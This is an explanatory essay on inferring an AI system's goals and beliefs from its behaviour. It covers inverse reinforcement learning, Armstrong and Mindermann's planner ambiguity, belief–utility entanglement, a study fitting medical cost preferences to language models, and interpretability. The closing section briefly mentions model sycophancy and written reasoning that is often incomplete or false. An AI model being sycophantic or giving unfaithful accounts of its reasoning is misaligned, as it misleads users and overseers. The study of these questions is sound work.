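Potential shaping, which Skalse and colleagues credit to work by Ng and others in 1999, changes the reward without changing the best policy. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′, where Φ assigns a number to each state and γ is the discount factor. The first step adds γΦ of the state it leads to, and the second step subtracts the same amount, because its reward is discounted by γ. These terms cancel along the whole history, and discounting shrinks the last one to zero. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, and it doesn't affect which policy is best because it is the same for every course of action from that state.

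Imagine a feed that shows one reader one story a day. The reader is either casual, and clicks once that day, or hooked, and clicks three times, whatever the story is. A calm story leaves the reader casual the next day, and an outrage story leaves the reader hooked. Let γ be ½, and suppose the feed gets one point per click. Setting Φ(casual) = 1 and Φ(hooked) = 3 gives:

| Reader today, story, reader tomorrow | Points for clicks | γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) | New reward |
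|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, calm, casual | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Casual, outrage, hooked | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Hooked, calm, casual | 3 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| Hooked, outrage, hooked | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

If the reader starts out casual, outrage every day is worth 1 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 4 in clicks, and calm every day is worth 2. Under the new reward the totals are 3 and 1, so outrage is ahead by 2 points in both cases.

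The new reward is 1.5 whenever the reader ends up hooked and 0.5 otherwise, regardless of today's clicks. Under the click reward, the feed hooks readers to get clicks, whereas under the new one hooking them is the goal and the clicks are a side effect. In this example, outrage stories and hooked readers always occur together, so the same numbers also fit a feed that values outrage stories and hooks readers only incidentally. A log of this feed, however long, gives no evidence for one of these accounts over the others.

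Analysts who want a single answer have to add a convention. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a policy depends only on the differences between actions in each state, so many rewards fit it and a further constraint is needed to select one. A common constraint sets the reward for one action to zero everywhere. If that action is showing a calm story, the feed gets one point for each outrage story and nothing for anything else. If the analyst instead requires the reward to depend only on the reader's state today, the result is the click count, up to rescaling. Either convention is a reasonable way to choose a reward, but someone who didn't know the analyst had used one could easily mistake the result for a discovery about the feed's motives.

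### Goals and decision procedures

Everything so far assumes that the system is good at getting what it values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as a decision procedure that takes in a reward function and produces a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function from it. Without further assumptions, any reward function will fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy.

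Take a robot that turns left at every junction. At least three accounts fit every turn it makes:

- It is a good planner that likes left. Turning left earns 1, anything else earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- It is a perfectly bad planner that dislikes left. Turning left earns −1, anything else earns 0, and the planner picks the action with the lowest reward.
- It is a fixed rule with no goal. Every action earns 0, and the planner turns left whatever the rewards are.

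Preferring the simplest account does little to narrow the choice among the three accounts of the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. Their argument starts from the shortest pair that fits the behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more lines turn the policy into each account. For the fixed rule, the planner outputs the policy. For the good planner, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does. For the bad planner, both the reward and the planner get a minus sign. All three accounts are therefore close to the shortest possible length.

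Reversing the signs in the correct account of what a system wants and how it chooses actions produces another account of about the same length, in which the system wants the exact opposite and always fails to get it. Both accounts fit the same behaviour, so simplicity cannot distinguish a system that wants to help us and succeeds from one that wants to harm us and always fails.

The proof assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy and the environment, so more observation would not help. It also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, one in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code. The result would fail in a language invented so that the correct pair could be written in one character and every other pair took an enormous amount of code. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the correct pair, at least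 if planners can read the code of a reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct account of a human being is much longer than these silly ones. They support this by pointing to how messy human error is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

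This part of the argument may not carry over to a simple AI system. "Show the stories with the most predicted clicks" is probably about as short as the silly accounts of a click-sorting feed, so simplicity would neither count against it nor single it out. The explanation that the system follows a fixed rule and has no goals is much more plausible for a machine than for a person, since plenty of software works that way and we take for granted that people have goals.

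### How much of a reward behaviour can fix

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are many such rewards, which they called "degeneracy". For example, The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats its alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, but the system's real goal need not be the reward with the widest margin.

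For different kinds of data, Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which utility functions would remain possible given an unlimited supply. "Noisy" here means that the system picks better options more often, with probabilities that follow the Bradley–Terry formula and a known level of noise.

| What the observer sees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
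| Noisy actions in every state | Potential shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length | Only the rewards for impossible steps |
| The same comparisons without noise | Positive rescaling and the rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments a good deal more |
| Choices between gambles over complete histories | Positive rescaling, shaping with the same Φ for all starting states, and the rewards for steps that cannot be reached |

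Noisy comparisons narrow down the utility function more than noiseless ones because, as in the Bradley–Terry fits, they show how far apart the utilities of two options are as well as which is higher. This only works if the noise has exactly the assumed form. If a feed always puts the highest score first, an auditor working from its log is closer to the noiseless case in the top row of the table.

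Recent work has not removed the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, for a system that chooses noisily, potential shaping remains possible "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the rewards for events that never occur are also undetermined.

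This ambiguity is often harmless. An engineer who wants to copy the two-state feed can use any reward that fits it, because they all lead to the same recommended stories. Skalse and colleagues give the general rule that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same answer to the question being asked.

Utility functions that explain the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in a new one. Suppose a news feed can show a story that is equally likely to please or annoy a reader. From the feed's behaviour, we can infer only the average reward for showing the story. If that average is 0, the reward could be 0 for either result, or +1,000 for pleasing the reader and −1,000 for annoying them. Now suppose the chance of pleasing the reader rises to 51 per cent. Under the first utility function, the story is still worth 0, but under the second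 it is worth 510 − 490 = 20, which could put it above everything else in the feed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that after any change in the odds of each action's outcomes, however small, two rewards that fit the same behaviour in the old environment can be the maximum distance apart in the new one. This distance runs from 0, where the rewards rank all policies alike, to 1. Changing the discount factor can have the same effect, unless the system's actions don't affect what happens next.

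### When the decision model is wrong

Each row of the table is based on the assumption that the analyst knows how the system gets from rewards to actions. Suppose the two-state feed does value clicks, but an analyst assumes that it considers only today's clicks. Those are the same whichever story it shows, so a feed that valued clicks would have no reason to prefer outrage. The analyst will conclude that it values outrage for its own sake. An analyst can just as easily make the opposite mistake. If the feed follows a crude rule that puts outrage first without regard to tomorrow, an analyst who assumes foresight may conclude that it plans to hook its readers.

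Skalse and Abate asked how wrong a decision model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If the model assumes that the system always chooses the best action, any error in that assumption can make the reward unreliable. A model that assumes noisy choice is more robust. Its inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly if the model's only error is the noise level, and it still identifies the best policy as long as the system takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes. Under either assumption, even a tiny error in the assumed odds of what follows each action can produce a reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

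Skalse and Abate show that, in the worst case, two almost identical policies can come from opposite rewards. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which give the system only very weak preferences. If a system picks A over B 501 times in 1,000, changing two of those choices would reverse its apparent preference. A mistake of that size would matter much less for a system with strong preferences, and Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the analysis to rewards above some minimum size.

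### Watching the system in other environments

If outrage stories and hooked readers always go together, an experimenter could separate them by showing the feed to readers who are driven away by outrage and hooked by calm stories. A feed that values hooked readers would switch to calm stories, while one that values outrage would not.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that observing an agent in new environments can narrow down its reward function. In one of their examples, the observer can't tell at first whether the agent values a state *y*, but learns that it does by watching it in a second environment. In another environment, the agent goes to *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and the rival state *x* is at least 11, which gives the observer some information about their relative value. An experimenter who can set up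 any environment can determine the reward to any chosen accuracy, apart from rescaling, and halving the permitted error takes only a roughly constant number of extra experiments.

Few experimenters have that much control, but partial control also helps. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reduced the ambiguity by combining several environments. The 2026 review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that an inferred reward will carry over to new conditions if the training environments differ enough, even when the data do not fix the reward completely. A developer can run such tests on a copy of a feed, but an outside auditor usually has to wait for conditions to change on their own.

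Observing a system in new environments doesn't reveal how its planner turns a utility function into behaviour. A system that always gets the opposite of what it wants behaves exactly like a competent system with the opposite utility function in every environment. For this reason, Armstrong and Mindermann regard the ambiguity between planner and utility function as worse than the other kinds.

### Modelling the errors

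Another remedy is to describe the ways a system might go wrong and infer its errors together with its preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated diners walking around a grid with two branches of a Donut Store, a Vegetarian Cafe and a Noodle Shop. Alice takes the shortest path towards the cafe but goes into a Donut Store on the way. Her choice is hard to explain by a preference for donuts, because the other branch was nearer, or by a preference for the cafe, because she stopped before reaching it.

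Evans and colleagues explain the path as the result of temptation. They multiply the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* measures impatience. Discounting this way makes people reverse their plans. For example, they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes they take the $100. Alice sets out for the cafe because she values it more, but doesn't foresee how much the donuts will tempt her when she is near them. Beth has the same tastes but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

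The researchers wrote a program that computes the probability of many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and random error, given the diner's path. They gave it three outings by one diner, who ate donuts twice and went to the cafe once. It computed a 0.59 probability that the diner preferred the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the trip to the cafe as random error.

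Of 50 people who saw the same outings, 54 per cent also chose the cafe. This is weak support, because the reported margin of 7 points already includes an even split. (For 50 independent answers, 7 points is about one standard error, so the usual 95 per cent margin would be about 14 points.) People's opinions are also only a stand-in for the truth, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge this when they call for other standards.

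A further experiment shows that several explanations can fit the same behaviour, and that a false belief can explain it in place of a preference. People explained Alice's path without knowing what she knew. Some thought she was unaware that the nearer branch was open, some that she liked the other branch better, and some that she gave in to temptation. The program gave its highest scores to the same three explanations, and ranked temptation below the other two.

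An analyst who models a system's possible errors can avoid assuming that the system most values whatever it chooses most often. But the result still depends on which errors the analyst includes and the prior probability given to each. When Evans and colleagues lowered the prior probability of random error, the probability that the diner preferred the cafe rose above 0.59. Human weaknesses may also be a poor guide to an AI system's errors, because the system may have weaknesses of its own, such as a language model's tendency to pick the first option.

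### Assumptions from outside the data

People often agree when they judge each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. They call these assumptions normative, because behaviour alone cannot supply them. Even an assumption as modest as "this system is usually competent" rules out the perfectly bad planner, but anyone who makes it cannot then count the system's competence as a finding.

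With software, there may be better grounds for such assumptions, because engineers know what they trained the system to do and can sometimes look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a strong hand and calling Bob's bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If she were a program, the first version would compute her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above one half, while the second would compute it from Bob's manner and call when it was below one half. Engineers could distinguish the two by reading the code, though not from this one call, provided that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really is that. In a large trained network, the internal quantities have no labels, so researchers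 have to work out what they mean.

### What an analyst may assert

Some researchers no longer try to recover a single true utility function. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks only for a reward that preserves how agents respond to one another. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an AI system might take under any model of the world compatible with its past behaviour. The same approach works for claims about a fitted utility function. An analyst can keep every function that fits the behaviour and assert only what is true of all of them.

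If the analyst assumes nothing about how the system decides, the functions agree on nothing beyond the behaviour itself. Suppose instead that the analyst has good grounds to think that the two-state feed pursues its reward competently, with noise of a known form, and has watched it in one environment. Every surviving function then agrees on these claims, and the analyst may assert them:

- From the same start, the feed ranks outrage every day above calm every day.
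- The utility gap between those two courses of action is so many times the gap between two others.
- The feed will keep favouring outrage as long as its options, the readers' reactions and its own way of deciding stay the same.

The surviving functions differ on these claims, so the analyst needs further evidence or has to state the assumption that settles them:

- The feed values clicks, or hooked readers, or outrage stories.
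- It would switch to calm stories if outrage began to drive readers away.
- It gives a particular value to something that never happened in the log.
- An outcome is bad for it, as opposed to worse than some other outcome.
- It cares more about its goal than another system does.

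## Separating what a system believes from what it wants

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. Beliefs enter the expected utility formula separately, as the probabilities Cr(*s*), so the utility function does not reveal them. Anyone who fits a utility function to choices made under uncertainty has to assume or estimate those probabilities, and a mistake about them will distort the fitted utilities. Choices alone do not determine both beliefs and utilities, but an analyst who already knows one can often work out the other.

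### One treatment, two explanations

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability *p*. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive and costs c_FP. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative and costs c_FN. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of treating is then (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and the expected cost of not treating is *p* × c_FN, so treating is at least as good when

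c_FN / c_FP ≥ (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *p* is 0.2, the right-hand side is 4. A doctor who thinks the disease unlikely, but considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment, has enough reason to treat. If *p* is 0.5, the right-hand side is 1, so a doctor who thinks the disease as likely as not, and considers both mistakes equally bad, also does. Someone who sees only the treatment can't tell which combination of belief and preference led to it.

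Watching more patients doesn't help if the doctors differ systematically. Suppose the second doctor always puts the odds of disease four times as high as the first does, and the first always minds a missed case four times as much as the second. They will treat exactly the same patients. From a thousand records, we could work out where the two doctors draw the line for treatment, but not how much that depends on their estimates of the odds and how much on their concern about missed cases.

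The post *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* gives an example with two billionaires, April and Autumn, who both fund a malaria charity at first. They think AI alignment research has a 0.001 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. In expectation that is 100,000 lives, fewer than the charity would save. Later they both switch to alignment research. April now thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of working. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about future generations have persuaded her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Both now value the research at 1 billion lives, so they make the same donations, although April changed her mind about a fact and Autumn about what matters.

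### Bets, and what money is worth

An obvious way to tell April from Autumn is to offer each a small bet that the research will work. At odds of 20 to 1, April should accept and Autumn should refuse. Leonard Savage based his 1954 theory of subjective probability on choices of this kind.

The method assumes that a dollar is worth as much to the bettor whether the research works or not. Economists call this assumption state-independent utility, and it can easily be false. If Autumn thinks that failed research would mean a catastrophe in which money is useless, she might accept the bet too, since she would lose her stake only in a world where she couldn't spend it.

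*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives a version of the standard example. A man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. The policy leaves her $10,000 worse off if he recovers and $90,000 better off if he doesn't. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think recovery is nine times as likely as paralysis, which means a 90 per cent probability of recovery. But she may value money more if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar is then worth nine times as much to her, her indifference implies a 50 per cent probability of recovery. If it is worth 81 times as much, the probability is 10 per cent.

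The same trick works for any set of choices between bets. Let μ(*s*) be the probability that the bettor gives to state *s*, and *u* the utility of money in that state. Pick any other probabilities μ′(*s*), as long as none is zero, and replace the utility in each state by

*u*′ = *u* × μ(*s*) / μ′(*s*)

Each probability multiplied by its utility is the same as before, so every bet has the same expected utility. Even an observer who knew every choice the wife would make between such bets couldn't tell the two accounts apart.

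New evidence might seem to separate beliefs from wants, because it should change what people believe and leave what they want alone. A comment on the billionaires post argues this with a startup that has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion. Its founder is more comfortable thinking of a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion, which has the same expected value. The founder then sees evidence that is twice as likely if the startup is going to succeed as if it is going to fail. The 10 per cent should rise to about 18 per cent, which nearly doubles the expected profit. The 90 per cent should rise only to about 95 per cent, but matching the new expected profit would take an impossible 164 per cent.

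This test exposes the founder only because he rescaled just the prize. The formula also rescales the alternatives. If he could take a salaried job instead, the formula divides the salary's value by 9 in the state where the startup would succeed and multiplies it by 9 in the state where it would fail. After the good news, the job's expected value falls by 42 per cent and the startup's rises by 5 per cent. The ratio between them changes exactly as much as in the honest account, so the founder makes the same choice in both. A changed choice after new evidence therefore separates beliefs from utilities only if the analyst can rule out utilities that vary with the state, which is reasonable for a salary but not for the wife's money.

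### What economists did about it

According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), Jacques Drèze set out this problem fully in 1961, and Robert Aumann did so later in a letter to Savage dated 8 January 1971. Savage admitted in their correspondence that the problem was "serious", but said he would live with it until something better came along. *Probabilities and Beliefs* (Karni, 1996) calls state-independent utility a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply, so the probabilities derived from a person's bets need not be that person's beliefs, even when those beliefs exist.

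Some theorists saw no need to find the real probabilities and utilities, because any pair that fits someone's choices predicts the same bets. Tsakas replied in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) that people often want to know beliefs for other reasons. For example, an investor who asks an expert about house prices wants to use the forecast, not to predict whether the expert will buy a house. Similarly, developers of a medical AI system may want to know its beliefs so they can correct its mistakes. If it treats too many people because it overestimates the risk of disease, they should give it better information, but that won't help if the cause is that it gives too little weight to the harm of needless treatment.

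The proposed solutions all need more than ordinary bets. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added hypothetical preferences, meaning what a person would choose if the states had given probabilities. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* points out that the beliefs derived this way depend on which probabilities the analyst picks, and develops a system, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, that avoids this problem. Drèze studied people who can influence which state comes about, because their effort is further evidence of what they expect and want.

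Tsakas's own solution is to ask about something the person has no stake in. Suppose the husband enters a drug trial in which he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The wife knows the odds, but not which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she has no reason to care which he got, so money is worth the same to her whichever it was. Researchers can therefore use ordinary bets to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he does not.

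Say her answers are 75 per cent if he recovers and 33⅓ per cent if he doesn't. Let *r* be the probability she gives to his recovery before she knows about the drug. Her answers have to average to the known 50 per cent, so

0.75*r* + 0.333(1 − *r*) = 0.5

which gives *r* = 0.4. If he recovers, there is a 25 per cent chance that he had the placebo, so recovery on the placebo has a joint probability of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. Dividing by the 0.5 chance of a placebo gives 0.2. She therefore thinks he has a 20 per cent chance of recovering without the drug, and nobody needed to know how much she values money in either case.

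The method still assumes that the drug has no side effects the wife would mind, that she thinks it affects recovery, and that her husband does not know he is in a trial. But researchers can choose a trial, or another proxy, that makes these assumptions plausible. Tsakas also suggests telling the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50 per cent chance the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are worthless.

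### Asking a language model for its probabilities

Researchers can ask a language model for its probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* They tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5, and counted GPT-5 as two models, one at the "High" setting, with a lot of reasoning before each answer, and one at "Minimal", with very little. The cases came from four domains: heart disease and diabetes, which drew on patient datasets, and fever and crying in young children, which drew on statistical models that clinicians had specified.

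The researchers described a patient and asked the model for the probability that the patient had the condition. Separately, they gave it the same description and asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They then looked for the costs that would best explain its decisions, given the probabilities it had reported. If *p* is the reported probability, the expected cost *L* of each decision is:

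- (1 − *p*) × c_FP for diagnosing the condition;
- *p* × c_FN for ruling it out;
- c_defer for deferring, whatever the patient has.

To allow for noise, they used the logit model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options:

P(*a*) = exp(−*L*(*a*)/β) / Σ exp(−*L*(*a*′)/β)

The sum runs over all three decisions. A larger β means noisier choices. As in other noisy fits, the overall scale is arbitrary, so the researchers set β to 1 and interpreted only the ratios c_FN/c_FP and c_defer/c_FP.

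For example, suppose the loss is 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease, diagnosing and ruling out both have an expected loss of 0.8, so deferring is the best choice. The formula predicts that the model will defer about 40 per cent of the time, diagnose about 30 per cent and rule out about 30 per cent. At a probability of 0.6, diagnosing has the lowest expected loss. The fitting program adjusts the losses to make the model's actual decisions as probable as possible.

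Yamin and colleagues also asked each model what costs it would use, once for the task in general and again for particular patients. They then counted how often the model chose the lowest-cost option under the stated or fitted costs. The last two columns below show the results when the prompt also included a probability, with the costs refitted.

| Model | Stated costs, general | Stated costs, by case | Fitted costs | Fitted, given its own probability | Fitted, given the true probability |
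|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Minimal | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5 High | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

Without a probability in the prompt, the fitted costs matched 61 to 82 per cent of decisions, while the stated costs matched 24 to 60 per cent. Picking one of the three decisions at random would match about 33 per cent, so GPT-5 Minimal's stated costs predicted its decisions worse than random guessing would. The comparison favours the fitted costs, though, because the researchers chose them to match these decisions. For Llama, the fitted costs did less than 1 percentage point better than the costs it stated case by case.

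Some of the good fits also provide little information. In some settings, the models deferred almost every time, and a deferral cost near zero fits those decisions almost perfectly, whatever the models believe and however they weigh the two kinds of mistake. Yamin and colleagues call the fitted costs revealed preferences, but no model had to treat anyone or face the consequences of its decisions.

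### Changing one part and predicting the effect

If beliefs and costs are separate parts of how a model decides, changing one should have a predictable effect while the other stays the same. Yamin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt, one telling the model which costs to use and the other giving it the true probability for each patient. For each, they calculated how much the total cost of the model's decisions should fall, given what was actually wrong with the patients, and compared this with how much it fell.

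For the cost prompts, the researchers first predicted improvements by replacing the model's fitted costs with the requested ones and keeping its reported beliefs. These predictions had a correlation of .56 with the actual improvements. When they instead used costs fitted to the model's decisions after the prompt, the correlation rose to .91. They conclude that the first correlation was weaker mainly because models only partly adopt the costs they are given. Fitted costs usually moved in the requested direction, but they often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes they moved the wrong way, most often for DeepSeek.

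The .91 is a good description of what happened, but it isn't a forecast, because the calculation uses decisions made after the prompt. The calculation also assumes that the prompt didn't change the model's beliefs. When the researchers asked for probabilities with the costs in the prompt, Llama's answers differed from its usual ones by 0.22 on a typical case, compared with 0.10 when it answered the usual question again. For DeepSeek, the figures were 0.16 and 0.09. Part of the apparent change in these two models' costs may therefore have been a change in belief.

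The probability prompts gave a much worse result. When the researchers replaced the model's reported probabilities with the true ones and kept its costs, the predictions had a correlation of −.26, meaning that the patients and models that better probabilities should have helped most tended to improve slightly less than the others. The correlation was .75 when the researchers also used costs fitted to the new decisions, so giving a model a probability had changed its apparent preferences as well as its information.

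### Why a probability looked like a preference

The models deferred less often when the prompt contained a probability. The only simple way to fit this change with the formula is to raise the deferral cost. In the example of the patient with a 0.2 probability of disease, suppose the share of deferrals falls from 40 to 10 per cent and the other two decisions rise to 45 per cent each. With the other costs held fixed, the deferral cost has to rise from 0.5 to 2.3, even though *p* is still 0.2.

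The models also became more decisive when the researchers gave them back their own probabilities, so better information about the patients cannot be the whole explanation. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the prompt changed the preferences that governed the models' choices. They did not test why it had this effect, and at least two explanations don't involve a change in what the models care about.

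A model may be unsure of its own estimate but treat a number in the prompt as settled. An unsure doctor often defers because a further test could change the estimate, but the formula gives deferral a fixed cost and has no term for what the doctor might learn. If the model defers for the same reason, the prompt changed how certain it was, and this appeared in the fit as a change in costs. Alternatively, the model may usually recommend a specialist out of habit and compare the risks only when the prompt gives it a number. In that case, the prompt changed how the model decides.

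A researcher could test the first explanation by varying the number's stated reliability, for instance by attributing it to a large study in one prompt and to a rough guess in another. If the models went back to deferring when told the number was a rough guess, uncertainty about the estimate would be the more likely cause.

### How far the checks on beliefs reach

All the fitted costs depend on the probabilities the models reported, which Yamin and colleagues checked in several ways. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10 per cent on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5 per cent, and averaging five reports for each patient changed it by less than 2 per cent. Including a set of costs in the prompt that asked for probabilities gave broadly similar cost ratios, except for Llama, whose ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs typically changed by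 0.59.

The researchers also tested whether a model's reported probability contained all the information about the patient's condition that its decision did. If the decisions still help predict who is ill after controlling for the reported probability, the model must be using information it didn't report. For every model except Llama, the ordinary question gave better results on this test than the question with costs attached.

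These checks work well for random error but are much weaker against a consistent bias. Independent noise mostly cancels out over many patients, but averaging five reports with the same bias leaves the bias in place. Suppose a model acts on odds of disease four times as high as those it reports. In choosing between diagnosing a condition and ruling it out, it will look like a model that reports its beliefs accurately and gives a missed case four times as much weight.

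The option to defer could expose some biases of this kind, but only because the formula assumes that deferral carries the same loss whether the patient is ill or healthy. This is the assumption of state-independent utility again, and it's doubtful in medicine, where delay usually harms the sick more than the healthy. If the two losses can differ, the analyst can again replace the bias with a different set of losses without changing which decision has the lowest expected loss.

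### Recovering beliefs from a known goal

An observer who knows an agent's utility function can learn a good deal about its beliefs from its choices. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and scores points only for curing the patient. A hidden variable, either 0 or 1, determines which treatment works. An experimenter sets the variable to 1 with probability α, tells the agent what α is, and looks for the value of α at which the agent switches treatments.

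Suppose treatment A can work only when the variable is , and treatment B only when it is 0. If the agent switches from B to A when α, the probability that the variable is 1, reaches 0.4, it must value the two treatments equally at that point. So 0.4 times the cure rate it expects from A when A can work equals 0.6 times the rate it expects from B when B can work, which makes B's rate two-thirds of A's. This inference requires knowing that the agent cares only about cures. If it also cared about the treatments' prices, the same switch would imply different cure rates.

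Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turned this into a general theorem. A causal model consists of a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the probabilities that go with each link. They proved that an observer can reconstruct such a model from the agent's choices, for all the variables that affect its utility, under these conditions:

- The observer knows the utility function.
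- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility, as when a system labels a scan without changing the patient.
- The best decision depends on what the environment is like.
- The agent knows which intervention the experimenter has made, and does nearly as well as possible under every one of a very large set of them. These include fixing or shifting any variable, hiding some of the agent's observations, and choosing between such changes at random.
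- The environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how much the utility varies but never its average.

The reconstruction is exact if the agent chooses perfectly. When its choices are slightly worse than that, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough for an agent to choose well under these interventions.

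They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A doctor who could do this in every possible ward would have to know the whole causal structure.

The conditions are demanding. The first requires the analyst to know the system's utility function, which is usually what an observer of an AI system wants to find out. Developers know the trained objective, but the system may have acquired a different goal. An analyst who uses the wrong utility function will attribute beliefs to the system that it doesn't have. The second condition excludes a feed whose stories turn casual readers into hooked ones, because its decisions change the clicks it can get later. Richens and Everitt expected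 that the proof could work without this condition. Levine describes a later result by Richens, Everitt and David Abel for agents that pursue goals of several steps. For goals made of *n* sub-goals, the error in the recovered probabilities shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so making the goals four times as long halves the error.

The theorem also offers no guarantee about a system with seriously mistaken beliefs, because an agent that does nearly as well as possible under every intervention must act as if its beliefs were nearly true. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the customer's address. When the drone puts the pizza down in traffic, an observer who is sure that it aims to deliver pizza can infer the error on the map, while one who is sure that the map is right will conclude that the drone wants pizza on the highway. An observer who is sure of neither faces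 the same problem as inferring a planner and a reward function together.

Richens and Everitt say that a robust agent must have learned a causal model. Levine says, more carefully, that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone else to write the model down, but that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents it internally.

### Interpreting a system from scratch

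Philosophers have considered the harder case, in which the interpreter knows neither the beliefs nor the desires. Donald Davidson called this task radical interpretation in 1973. His interpreter observes only a person's behavior and has to work out their beliefs, their desires and the meanings of their words all at once. To start, the interpreter has to assume that the person is broadly rational and mostly right about the world.

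David Lewis replied in 1974 with an imaginary subject called Karl. Lewis's interpreter starts with all the physical facts about Karl, including what happens in his brain, and tries to work out the rest, including what Karl believes and wants. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that this project was never practical for people, because nobody knows that much about a brain. Researchers can know nearly everything about the computations in an AI system, so the project may be practical for AI.

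Chalmers proposes aiming for a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, how confident it is, and what it is trying to achieve. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a 0.8 probability that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He stresses that finding a concept inside a system isn't enough. A bank's system might represent a certain group often being refused loans, either because it believes this happens or because it aims to make it happen. Only a method that distinguishes the two would help someone worried about discrimination.

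Current methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. In one experiment that Chalmers discusses, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and trained a probe to read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. When they changed that activity to represent a white piece on one square instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the changed board. This is good evidence of something like a belief, because the internal state corresponded to the board and affected the moves.

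But the researchers had to know the true state of the board to train the probe, and nobody has a similar record of a system's true goals. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a probe to predict utilities, they used the utilities they had already fitted to the model's choices, so any mistake about the model's beliefs in that fit carried over to the probe.

Other methods have their own problems. Researchers can break a language model's activity down into millions of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Chalmers mentions one that is active when the model is sycophantic. This feature might be part of a goal of pleasing the user, but it might equally just accompany sycophantic answers. Models can also write out their reasoning, which may include goals and probabilities, but these accounts are often incomplete or false.

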